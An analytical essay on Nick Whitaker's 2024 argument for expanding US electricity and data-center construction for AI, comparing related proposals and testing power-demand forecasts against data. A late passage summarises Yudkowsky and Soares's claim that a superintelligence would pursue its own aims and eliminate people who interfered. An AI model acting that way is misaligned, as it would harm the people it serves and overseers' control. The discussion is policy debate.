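# Nick Whitaker's case for building American energy and computing capacity for AI

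## What Whitaker argued in 2024

Nick Whitaker writes on technology policy as a fellow of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York. He is also a founder and editor of *Works in Progress*, a magazine about economic growth and human progress, and previously worked at the RAND Corporation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Nick Whitaker* page. In July 2024 the institute published his report *A Playbook for AI Policy* (the Playbook), addressed to the next administration. Much of it concerns espionage, immigration, weapons tests and deepfakes, and the passage on energy takes up about a page. There he argues that the United States can keep its lead in AI only if it produces far more electricity and makes it easier to build the data centers that use it.

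The argument relies on a few technical terms. *Compute* is the processing power developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centers. *Training* means building a model from data, and *inference* means running the finished model for users. Megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW) measure power at a given moment, and 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy used over time. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW and would supply nearly 9 TWh if it ran nonstop for a year.

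*Permitting* covers the approvals needed to build a power plant, power line, factory or data center. One of the main federal laws, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of projects they fund or approve. *Interconnection* is the study and approval process by which a power plant or a large user joins the grid. Whitaker leaves interconnection out of his energy passage, although a new plant with all its permits cannot sell power to the grid until it completes that process.

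### The chain of argument

Whitaker argues that access to advanced AI could become a decisive economic advantage, since these systems might take over the work of accountants and data scientists and make discoveries of their own. He expects the military effects to be even larger. AI "will likely become the single key military technology", he writes, because it could fly and steer weapons, advise commanders and speed up the design of further weapons. He concludes that letting an adversary win would be irresponsible policy.

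The argument for power plants relies on scaling laws, the pattern in which models have improved fairly predictably as developers gave them more data, size and compute. If that pattern continues, a country that runs short of compute will also fall behind in models, and compute requires electricity. Whitaker admits in an endnote that the trend could break or that data could run out, but he considers scaling laws one of the best tools for anticipating progress.

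Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI may decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. The United States leads in AI and must keep that lead.
3. To guard against foreign espionage, developers should train the most advanced models in the United States.
4. Training them there will take much more electricity than the country now has to spare.
5. Government should therefore deregulate energy production and data-center construction, so that supply can grow.

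For the fourth step, Whitaker relies on a projection from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the power needed to train a single leading model grows tenfold every two years. He gives much less support for the third and fifth steps. The third gets a single sentence. The fifth depends on regulation being what limits supply, but he cites no plant or power line that a particular rule has delayed.

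Whitaker's second argument for the same conclusion is that even if AI uses less power than the trend implies, developers will go where industrial electricity is cheap, and cheap energy will also help American manufacturing. This argument is the more robust of the two because it holds even if the forecast is wrong. It is also less urgent, because it is a reason to want cheap electricity in general and no particular reason to hurry on behalf of AI.

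Whitaker wants the United States to use every source of energy, from solar and wind to nuclear and natural gas, especially those that companies can deploy quickly. He says gas production could expand fast in the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing formation in Pennsylvania. He argues that fracking must stay legal and that, where possible, government should fast-track projects and exempt them from "onerous environmental reviews". He also calls for much more baseload generation, meaning plants that run around the clock, and for permitting reform that would allow data centers on an unprecedented scale.

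The passage has data-center construction in its title but contains very little about data centers. Whitaker identifies no permit, zoning rule or agency that obstructs them, and he names NEPA only when discussing chip factories. He acknowledges that his principles are "only detailed sketches". An official who wanted to carry out the energy passage would know the general direction but would have to work out nearly everything else.

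### The energy compromise

Whitaker explained some of his reasoning that summer in an interview with City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine. Jordan McGillis, its economics editor, asked what he would tell the president and the cabinet. Whitaker gave two ideas, a massive expansion of energy production and better cybersecurity at the AI labs, and said they belong together.

His worry was the Persian Gulf. Journalists had reported that AI companies were considering investments in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and some of their possible partners there had ties both to the local governments and to China. If models soon acquired serious military uses, the United States would have put potential weapons in places where it could not control who got hold of them. Whitaker did not think the labs wanted to go. In his account they were looking abroad because their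 need for power was rising quickly while American energy production had hardly grown in ten years. (He must mean electricity, since the Playbook itself cites a decade of fast growth in petroleum.)

Whitaker proposed what he called an "energy compromise". The government would reform permitting and license federal land to people who could expand energy production on it. In return, the AI labs would take national security seriously by defending themselves against hackers and spies. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to join, while Meta and the French company Mistral mattered less. He expected people across the political spectrum to accept the deal.

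The compromise fixes a weakness in the third step of the argument by asking for secure labs as well as domestic construction. Training a model on American soil protects it only if the lab that trains it is also secure. New power plants would not have prevented the one theft that Whitaker describes at any length. In March 2024, federal authorities arrested Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in Newark, California, and accused him of stealing more than 500 confidential files on AI. Whitaker writes that Ding pasted company documents into Apple Notes, exported them as PDFs and sent them to his personal email.

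However, federal land and the idea of a trade appear in the interview but not in the Playbook's energy passage. In the Playbook, Whitaker proposes imposing security requirements whether or not a lab has had a power plant built for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, would write new rules for companies whose AI systems have substantial military uses. The rules would require cybersecurity at least as strict as the federal standard for protecting unclassified government information.

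The two versions are hard to reconcile. If the Commerce Department can compel better security, the labs have little left to offer in return for help with energy. If it cannot, the government needs a way to withhold that help from a lab that breaks its word. General permitting reform is poorly suited to this, because a faster permit for a gas plant helps every customer on the grid. Federal land would work better, because the government can attach conditions to a license. Whitaker did not spell this out in the interview, but it makes the land proposal more important to the compromise than his brief mention of it suggests.

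By late 2024, Whitaker had extended his case beyond the United States. On *Nick Whitaker on AI Policy Principles*, a podcast from the Center for AI Policy, which lobbies for AI safety, he told host Jakub Kraus that he would like to see AI infrastructure spread across allied Western countries, so that each could run AI agents on servers at home. He again named permitting and energy production as the key barrier, and said he would accept coal as well as gas, nuclear, solar and wind. This fits the Playbook if training stays in the United States and allies host mainly inference, though Whitaker did not make that distinction himself.

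### Chip factories

AI developers need chips as well as electricity, and most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered federal money to firms that build semiconductor factories in the United States. Whitaker supports that aim but argues that the law's funding slows construction, because federal money triggers a NEPA review of each project. He says these reviews could delay construction by at least two years and probably longer, an estimate that comes from Phillip Singerman and Alexander Kersten of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He proposes fully exempting CHIPS Act projects from environmental review. Bills to ease the restrictions had found support in both parties, he noted, but none had succeeded by July 2024.

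He would also remove the law's diversity provisions, of which he lists three. The first sets up programs to increase participation by disadvantaged people and by businesses owned by minorities, veterans or women. The second covers only minority-owned and women-owned businesses. The third creates a chief diversity officer at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. Whitaker's case that these provisions cause delay is much weaker than his case about NEPA. It is hard to see how a diversity officer at the National Science Foundation could slow the construction of a fab. His source is an opinion article in *The Hill*, and he doesn't estimate how much time any of the three provisions adds.

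Whitaker's remaining proposal on chips is to reserve existing grants for companies that aim to make state-of-the-art AI chips. He mentions two technologies, advanced nodes and CoWoS. Advanced nodes are the manufacturing processes that produce the smallest and most efficient transistors. CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", is a packaging method that places processors and memory side by side on a common base so that data can move between them quickly. Packaging belongs on the list because the United States would still depend on Taiwan if American fabs had to send their finished processors there for assembly.

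The NEPA exemption is the most precise of Whitaker's proposals for building in the United States. He identifies the law, why it applies, the length of the delay and the change he wants. His passage on energy contains no proposal this specific.

### How much weight compute carries

Elsewhere in the same report, Whitaker seems to give power and compute lower priority. He calls researcher talent "the single largest advantage of the United States" and writes that building the biggest data centers is necessary but not enough. He reports that about two-thirds of doctoral students in AI and machine learning at American universities come from abroad, and that 90% of those students take a job in the country after graduating and 80% are still there after five years. His immigration proposals are also far more detailed than his energy proposals. For instance, he specifies which green-card categories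 Congress should exempt from annual caps and proposes a 45-day limit for processing one of the forms.

Whitaker argues that protecting algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a lab get more out of the same compute, would hold back rivals more effectively than export controls on advanced chips. Better chips give only "marginal advantages", he writes, whereas a thief who took two years of algorithmic improvements could easily make a tenfold gain at no additional cost. He cites a finding that better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every nine months.

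On Whitaker's figures, the compute requirement halves every nine months, so it falls by a factor of about 6.3 in two years (2 to the power of 24/9). The tenfold gain he describes would take about two and a half years. In the projection he borrowed from Aschenbrenner, the power used for a leading training run grows tenfold over the same two years. The two gains multiply, so a lab with both would gain a factor of about 63, compared with six or ten for a lab with only one. These numbers are crude, since image recognition may be a poor guide to language models and newer chips do more work per watt, but nothing in them suggests that compute is a minor factor.

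Whitaker's remark about marginal advantages is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If better chips matter so little, it is not obvious why taxpayers should subsidise the most advanced ones. He could reasonably answer that the subsidies are meant to secure supply and that the remark concerns only what a rival gains from slightly newer hardware, but he doesn't make this distinction.

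There is a further difficulty in one of Whitaker's endnotes, where he says that algorithmic secrets matter more than a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. His reason is that stolen weights give a thief one model, while stolen methods let the thief train stronger ones later. But a data center in the Gulf mainly puts the weights at risk. The danger to the methods is real, since some of the training code would be on the foreign machines too, but the methods are also in the heads and laptops of researchers, most of whom already work in the United States. The case for generating the electricity at home depends partly on the data center's location, and that location matters less the more highly Whitaker rates secrets over weights.

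CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a podcast with two of the think tank's researchers, starts instead from the premise that "the binding constraint is physical". This need not contradict Whitaker, because researchers could be the United States' largest advantage over its rivals even if a shortage of electricity is the first thing to hold it back. Read this way, the Playbook is consistent and gives electricity a definite but limited role. More electricity lets American researchers use their advantage, but it cannot make up for their leaving or for the theft of their work.

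### Reception and the objection to the framing

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries above all about humans losing control of it, gave the Playbook a largely favourable review, which a user called Phib reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mowshowitz called the core principles "remarkably good" and agreed with most of the proposals. He commented at length on export controls and on testing large models. But he mentioned energy deregulation in only one line of his summary, without discussing it, and left the chip proposals out of the summary, so we can infer little from his approval about the part of the report on building. Center for AI Policy's *A Playbook for AI* (2024), a friendly but mixed commentary, is also of little help on that part. It identified the main theme as "protectionism", meaning keeping foes out and secrets in, and did not discuss electricity.

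Mowshowitz also states that Whitaker wrote the Playbook "in consultation with Leopold Aschenbrenner". This is plausible, since Aschenbrenner had published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the coming of superhuman AI and the contest with China, a month earlier, and Whitaker cites it for both lab security and the power projection. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* that Aschenbrenner had written for *Works in Progress* and launched a hedge fund alongside the essay. The fund bets on chipmakers, infrastructure and power companies, and it lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. Whitaker had a financial interest of his own by late 2024, when Kraus introduced him as chief operating officer of an AI investment fund in the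 San Francisco Bay Area, without naming it. The projection behind the fourth step therefore came from someone who went on to invest in its coming true. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a more independent source would be better.

The main criticism came from Phib, who suggested that national security might be a poor way to frame the future of AI and pointed readers to another forum post, "Against Aschenbrenner". That post draws on political scientist Nathan Sears's research into how governments respond to dangers that face everyone. Governments that treat such a danger as a threat to all of humanity can justify collaboration and mutual restraint, but Sears found that when they treat it as a matter of national security, the wider effort tends to fail and their actions often make the danger worse. The post criticizes Aschenbrenner's essay, not the Playbook, but the same criticism applies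 to the first two steps of Whitaker's argument. If the United States builds power plants to beat China, China has a reason to build faster too, and neither side will find it easy to slow down for safety.

Mowshowitz had a related fear that officials in Washington who adopted the Playbook for its national-security case might never learn why it included precautions. They could then drop or weaken those precautions and push ahead with the parts that speed AI up. Energy deregulation is one of those parts.

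Whitaker partly answers these criticisms in the same report. He would require both the developer and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to evaluate any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would check, among other things, whether the model could spread on its own or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. He would also make the reporting of AI incidents mandatory and publicly fund interpretability (the study of why models produce the outputs they do) and methods for supervising systems too complex for people to grade. Mowshowitz himself pointed out that the evaluation rule implies some restraint before release, which makes it stricter than SB 1047, the California safety bill of that year. Whitaker therefore does not ignore safety, but the criticism about cooperation still holds because all of these measures are domestic.

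Whitaker addressed the race more directly on the Center for AI Policy podcast. He argued that a country that is well ahead has time to be careful, so a large American lead keeps the United States out of a reckless contest in which both sides neglect control of the technology. This is a serious argument, and it works if the leader spends that time on safety, but the Playbook contains no rule for when to do so. Asked how the United States could stop others from catching up, Whitaker suggested that it might use AI to find backdoors in foreign data centers and disable them, and he saw it as an advantage that nobody would die. If the Chinese government expected such an attack, it would have good reason to hurry and very little reason to negotiate.

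## Allied proposals for building energy and data centers

Whitaker wants more electricity mainly for AI. Many writers in progress studies, the intellectual movement around *Works in Progress*, believe that much cheaper and more plentiful energy would raise growth across the whole economy. They treat this *energy abundance* as a goal in itself.

### Energy abundance in progress studies

J. Storrs Hall makes the case at book length in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, published in 2021 by Stripe Press, an arm of the payments company that also backs *Works in Progress*. According to Hall, the energy available to people grew by about 7% a year for some three centuries, a trend he names after the historian Henry Adams. Population growth, better efficiency and greater use per person all contributed. Use per person stopped growing in the United States in the 1970s. Hall thinks this explains why so many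 of the technologies people expected at the time, such as flying cars, never arrived, since they need far more energy than the things they would replace. He blames regulation, especially of nuclear power, and a culture that came to see energy use as a vice.

In "Energy Superabundance" (2022), Eli Dourado and Austin Vernon describe what people could do with much cheaper energy, such as desalinating seawater, growing food indoors and travelling faster. *Works in Progress* has published similar essays, including Benjamin Reinhardt's "Making energy too cheap to meter".

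Cheaper energy modestly lowers the cost of things people already make. Americans spend roughly 6% of national income on energy, so halving the price would save them about 3%, a one-time gain. The bigger claim about growth depends on new uses that nobody attempts today because the energy would cost too much, and those are hard to forecast. The historical record is also inconclusive, because countries use more energy as they get richer, and the flattening of energy use in the 1970s coincided with oil shocks, more efficient machines and a shift toward services.

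Whitaker came close to this view in the City Journal interview. He said that even if someone doubts AI will keep scaling so fast, more electricity "would be a great thing for this country". He mentioned manufacturing and energy bills in places like New York, and called AI "just a galvanizing force" for increasing the supply.

When Kraus asked Whitaker on the Center for AI Policy podcast what he had learned from progress studies, Whitaker gave two lessons, neither about energy. The first was that growth at the technological frontier comes from new ideas, so AI systems that could find and apply ideas by themselves might become the biggest driver of growth. The second was that people use new technology both to improve their lives and to wage war, so institutions have to direct it toward good ends. Whitaker thus differs from Hall, who describes a shortage of energy holding back machines. He sees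 ideas as the scarce resource, and electricity matters to him because it runs the computers that may produce them.

There is little sign of direct influence either. In the Playbook's energy passage, Whitaker cites Aschenbrenner, the energy analyst Mark Mills and news reports, but not Hall, Dourado and Vernon, or any energy essay from his own magazine. He may well have absorbed their ideas as an editor, but the passage does not depend on them.

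### Special Compute Zones

The proposal closest to Whitaker's energy compromise comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. In 2025 it proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where the federal government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW each. IFP estimated that 5 GW was about 50 times the size of the largest clusters then running.

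IFP argues that a market failure leaves AI companies with too little reason to protect their models from theft. A company that spent enough on security to keep out Chinese state hackers could fall behind competitors that didn't, and the public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model. If the government makes help with energy conditional on security, that help makes up for the cost of security, and a company no longer falls behind by spending on it.

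A White House "czar" would begin by listing possible sites. IFP favors federal land, existing nuclear sites, coal plants close to retirement and areas with good geothermal resources. Training clusters can go to any of these, since they don't need to be near the model's users. The government would then speed up permits inside the zones by using emergency provisions and exemptions in NEPA. It would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to order manufacturers to supply the zones with turbines, transformers and switchgear before other customers.

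The same law would allow federal loans for new kinds of power plant, which struggle to raise money because their costs are unpredictable. A customer's promise to buy the power often isn't enough. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, had agreed to sell 26% of a planned plant's output to a group of Utah utilities at $59 per megawatt-hour. When interest rates and the price of materials rose, it needed them to buy 80% at $89. They refused, and the deal collapsed. The risk for a gas plant is that the data center stops buying its power too soon, since AI chips last about four years and a gas turbine takes closer to 20 to earn back its cost.

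IFP is especially hopeful about enhanced geothermal power, in which one well sends cold water into fractured hot rock and two others bring the hot water up. It assumes that each set of three wells yields 10 MW, so a 5 GW cluster would need 500 sets, or 1,500 wells. Oil and gas companies drilled enough wells in five shale regions over five years to support more than 130 GW on the same assumption. This is good evidence that the country has enough drillers and rigs, but it doesn't show that the wells would produce as much power as IFP assumes. The pilot plant that IFP cites, Fervo's Project Red, produced only 3.5 MW.

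In return, companies would have to secure their staff, hardware, networks and supply chains against the most sophisticated attackers. Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology, lists the measures in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. Federal agencies would write better security specifications, help design the data centers, set up background checks for people with access to sensitive hardware, and protect shipments. A government team would also try to break in, to find weaknesses before an enemy did. This federal help makes sense if, as IFP believes, private companies lack the expertise to do the security work alone.

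This proposal supplies most of what was missing from Whitaker's bargain. He had no obvious way to withhold general permitting reform from a lab that broke its commitments. A loan, a lease or priority for turbines goes to a particular company, so the government can attach conditions and enforce them. IFP cites the CHIPS Act as a precedent, because the Commerce Department can take back money from recipients who violate their security conditions. IFP's approach requires a much more active government. Whitaker mostly wants to remove rules, whereas IFP would also have officials lend money and decide whose turbines ship first. Because a priority order doesn't increase the supply of turbines, some other customer has to wait longer for one.

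### Anthropic's plan for the executive branch

In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requested similar help, from which it would benefit. It estimated that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of companies doing the same, training the most advanced models would take 20 to 25 GW. Anthropic thought such a data center could take up to two years to build, so developers would need permits by 2026.

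Anthropic proposed leasing Defense and Energy Department land for data centers, near other federal land that could supply the power. Developers there could avoid state and local zoning, which Anthropic names among the most common causes of failed energy projects. But building on federal land triggers NEPA, which a project on private land can often avoid if it needs no federal money or approval. This is why Anthropic and IFP both focus so much on speeding up NEPA reviews. Anthropic's main remedy is a single "programmatic" review of the environmental effects that data centers have in common, so that each project has less to study. Whitaker's suggestion of licensing federal land would also trigger the reviews he wants to escape, which he did not mention in the interview.

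Anthropic argues that the executive branch could do everything in the report without new authority from Congress, including requiring utilities to connect certain projects to the grid if national security demanded it. Executive action is usually quicker than passing a law, but a later president can reverse it, and courts can decide that an agency has stretched an old law too far. IFP relies on executive power just as heavily, and it notes that the first Trump administration lost many lawsuits because it rushed to rescind rules. A new law is harder to undo, and Congress had recently passed one. In October 2024 President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempts certain factories with CHIPS Act funding from NEPA review, granting part of what Whitaker had asked for.

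Anthropic's summary of its proposals includes leases, faster reviews, transmission lines and loans for equipment makers, but no security duties for the labs in return. IFP proposes much of the same help but asks for something in exchange.

### Building with allies

Whitaker, IFP and Anthropic all want the largest training clusters to be in the United States. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies should build them together.

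They estimate that about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, compared with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. American projects are also fast. In the United States, a large data center takes about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These times exclude early planning and land permits, and therefore some of the delay that permitting reform is meant to fix.

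To see what those months are worth, the authors modeled the costs and revenues of a 100 MW data center in ten countries. The American one has a lifetime value of about $10 billion, and various setbacks would reduce that as follows:

| Setback | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
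| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

These results weaken Whitaker's argument that developers would go where industrial electricity is cheap. On this model, they should be willing to pay double the American price to open a year sooner. IFP's figures help explain why. In 2024 it cost about $45,000 per chip to build a data center with Nvidia's H100s, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity added only about 5% to that. Cheap power would still help factories and households, but AI companies care much more about how soon they can get it.

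The paper's main result, the cost of delay, largely restates its assumption about the cost of capital. The model discounts future income at about 6% a year, and at that rate, delaying any stream of income by a year cuts its present value by 5.7% (1 − 1/1.06), close to the paper's estimate of 5.5%. That estimate is probably too low for a leading lab, because the model values computing time at market prices and doesn't count the research lead a rival might gain during the delay.

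The estimate is still useful for judging bargains like IFP's. If the value of saving a year grows in proportion to a cluster's size, which is a crude assumption, saving a year on a 5 GW cluster would be worth more than $27 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of security. But the government can offer faster construction only where it controls the delay. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and a company that can build so easily has little reason to accept a federal zone and its conditions. Whitaker's general deregulation would put more companies in that position, which would reduce the labs' need for his energy compromise.

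Phillips-Robins and colleagues are also wary of using the Defense Production Act to move some customers ahead of others, because officials could easily misjudge such a fast-changing industry. They would rather help manufacturers produce more.

The authors imply that AI training need not stay on American soil. They want democracies to host the development of the most advanced AI, and they argue that the United States cannot build enough by itself because its grid and equipment suppliers are under strain and local opposition is growing. Some foreign customers will also need computing nearby, for speed or to comply with privacy laws. Canada could offer hydropower, northern Europe wind and a cool climate, and Australia sunshine. Governments could steer construction toward these countries by giving them easier access to advanced chips in exchange for shared standards, including on data center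 security. The authors say they want democracies to stay ahead, but don't want AI infrastructure to grow faster overall.

They share Whitaker's distrust of the Gulf and can add the risk of war to his worry that models trained there would end up in China. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. The UAE ranks first in the Carnegie model only because the main scenario ignores the war. With a year's delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, it falls to sixth.

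The disagreement over allies is largely about who can protect a cluster. IFP argues that thieves are less likely to try, or to succeed, in the United States because American intelligence agencies have more resources and power to respond there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede part of this, writing that governments can more easily regulate and inspect companies that have built on their territory, and that a country keeps control of its military models by training them at home. Shared standards would make a data center in Finland safer, but they wouldn't give Washington the authority there that it has in Texas. The paper therefore makes a better case for placing inference and less sensitive training with allies than for sending them the most dangerous models. This is close to the most natural reading of Whitaker's podcast comments on allies.

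### The split among abundance advocates

By 2026, "abundance" had also become the name of a political movement, strongest among moderate Democrats, that wants to make it easier to build housing, energy and infrastructure. Its supporters disagreed about whether data centers should also be easier to build. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, whom many count among its leaders, celebrated a $20 billion investment by Amazon in 2025, but in August 2026 he signed an order setting strict standards for data centers.

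Adam Thierer and Ed Tarnowski criticize Shapiro in R Street Institute's *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem* (2026). They argue that the order will delay companies in permitting, exclude them from fast-track approval and leave them unsure of the rules, which keep changing, while China races to build. They accept that communities have legitimate questions, but they attribute much of the opposition to misinformation and suggest that Shapiro changed his position in response to polls. They side with John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, who has called a moratorium "China First".

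The case for imposing conditions on developers doesn't depend on misinformation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want more data centers, write that people worried about energy prices, the environment and their jobs need answers, since local opposition and lawsuits can delay projects for years. They suggest faster approval for developers who use clean energy or pay for new power plants and grid upgrades. If Thierer and Tarnowski describe Shapiro's order correctly, it makes demands without offering faster approval in return. AI has not been the galvanizing force that Whitaker hoped for. Data centers are unpopular enough that linking new power plants to them may reduce support for the plants.

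Members of the movement also disagree about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Matthew Yglesias, a columnist who has long argued for building more, wrote *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) after Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned over the risk of human extinction. Yglesias wants to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds ever better AI. He points out that many employees at the leading labs share Coxon's fear. He says skeptics should answer the argument about risk instead of dismissing the people who make it as weird, since founders of successful long-shot companies tend to be weird too.

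On the other side, Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to a dislike of the risk and disruption that come with technology-driven capitalism. A permanent ban goes much further than preventing a reckless sprint, so a reader could partly agree with both men. Pethokoukis, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, also argues more specifically in *Superintelligence soon* (2026) that the economics of one prominent scenario, AI 2040, are weak even if its technological forecast is right.

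Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Reason. His review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, rejects their case for a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI through training and can't fully specify its goals, so a superintelligence would pursue its own aims and eliminate people who interfered. They would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight, and would have an international coalition destroy rogue data centers by cyberattack or sabotage. Chilson thinks this proposal is extreme and would outlaw promising progress. Whitaker has also suggested disabling foreign data centers by cyberattack, but to protect an American lead, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop.

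A person who shares Yglesias's fear can still want cheap electricity for factories and homes, and Hall's argument for energy would still hold if superintelligence were banned. Whitaker's main argument is more vulnerable to that fear because he justifies building quickly by the need to win in AI. Anyone who thinks the race itself is the danger will want the 5 GW training clusters built later or not at all.

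## How much power AI needs and what limits the supply

A reader can accept Whitaker's account of the race with China and still doubt his factual claims that AI's demand for power will grow as fast as he projected and that regulation is what keeps supply from growing with it.

### The projection for a single training run

Whitaker estimates that training one state-of-the-art model took 10 MW of constant power in 2022 and 100 MW in 2024. He extends the trend to 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. With t as the year, the formula is:

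P(t) = 10 MW × 10^((t − 2022)/2)

Power therefore grows by a factor of about 3.16 (the square root of 10) every year.

Whitaker writes that the last figure, 100 GW, would be "25% of current U.S. energy production". American power plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Running 100 GW for a full year uses 876 TWh, or just under 20% of that. Whitaker's source, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay titled *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, gives "more than 20%" based on a slightly lower total, so Whitaker seems to have rounded up. He must also mean electricity, because 876 TWh is only about 3% of all the energy Americans use. These errors matter much less than whether a training run will ever need 100 GW.

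Aschenbrenner meant his calculation to be rough. He assumed that compute in the largest training clusters would keep growing about 3.16-fold a year, and that computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip would always need 1 kW. On those assumptions, the clusters' electricity use grows exactly as fast as their compute.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of compute and power, separated the factors in a paper with the electricity research institute EPRI. Training compute had in fact grown faster than Aschenbrenner assumed, at 4 to 5 times a year. But leading chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, and developers spread the work over longer runs, whose duration grew by 26% to 50% a year. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 for efficiency and by about 1.4 again for duration gives 2.3, close to the 2.2-fold annual growth in power that Epoch observed. The difference between 2.2 and 3.16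 compounds quickly:

| Year | Whitaker's series | Same start, growing 2.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100 MW | 48 MW |
| 2026 | 1 GW | 234 MW |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 5.5 GW |

Epoch's own forecast for 2030 is 4 to 16 GW. The upper end is higher than the last figure in the table because labs may not want to wait for ever longer runs and would then need more chips at once. Even 16 GW is less than a sixth of Whitaker's figure.

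### Runs and sites in 2026

Whitaker's series implies a 1 GW training run in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run in the middle of that year was still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 GWh, an average of about 130 MW if it lasted 100 days. Poleg's dashboard *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch's data up to August 2026, also puts the record at a little over 100 MW. Labs disclose little about their newest models, so researchers may have missed a larger run, but it would have to draw about eight times as much power as Grok 4's to match the projection.

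Data centers come much closer. The largest in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 MW for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other needs would add roughly 20%, bringing the total to about 1.2 GW, compared with San Diego's average use of 800 MW.

A site can be this much larger than any known training run because companies divide it among experiments, inference and several training jobs. Aschenbrenner's series describes the largest training clusters, which he noted labs also need for experiments and failed runs. Whitaker presented it as the power needed to train a single model. The series was about right for 2026 as a forecast of the power for sites, but far too high as a forecast of the power for training one model.

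The sites also look likely to fall behind the series, which calls for 10 GW in 2028. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW of IT power by the middle of that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Sites in Epoch AI's database take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt, so a company that wanted 10 GW in one place by the end of 2028 would probably have to be building it already.

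Labs could instead link several sites, which would make power easier to find because each site would need only part of the total. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, and Epoch has sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of only about 7 GW (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

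### National demand

For energy policy, the national total matters more than any single training run. Whitaker gives no national figure, but Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. That is an average of 20 GW, including ordinary computing such as email and video as well as AI.

Newer forecasts are several times higher. Ostrovsky, who writes for Epoch, calculates that AI data centers in the United States could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* lists more than 80 GW of data centers that could open by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. (At full power, 80 GW would use only 701 TWh, so the capacity figure probably leaves out cooling.) In a joint paper, Epoch and EPRI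 were more cautious and considered more than 50 GW of American AI capacity plausible.

Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for the whole country matches what Whitaker projected for one training run. An official who believed the Playbook might therefore plan for roughly the right amount of power but would be wrong about why the country needs it.

The 100 GW forecast could be met even if growth slowed. Epoch estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, US capacity would have to grow by about 46% a year to reach 100 GW at the end of 2030. That is slower than the recent growth in data centers' power needs, which Ostrovsky reports have been roughly doubling each year. But the starting point is uncertain, as Epoch's earlier paper assumed that the United States had only 5 GW.

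Aschenbrenner also projected AI's total power demand, but Whitaker did not use those projections. Aschenbrenner expected AI worldwide to need power equal to about 5% of American electricity by 2026, or roughly 25 GW, which was a good forecast. His figure for 2030 was 100% of American electricity, about five times Ostrovsky's estimate for the United States.

### The case that demand is overstated

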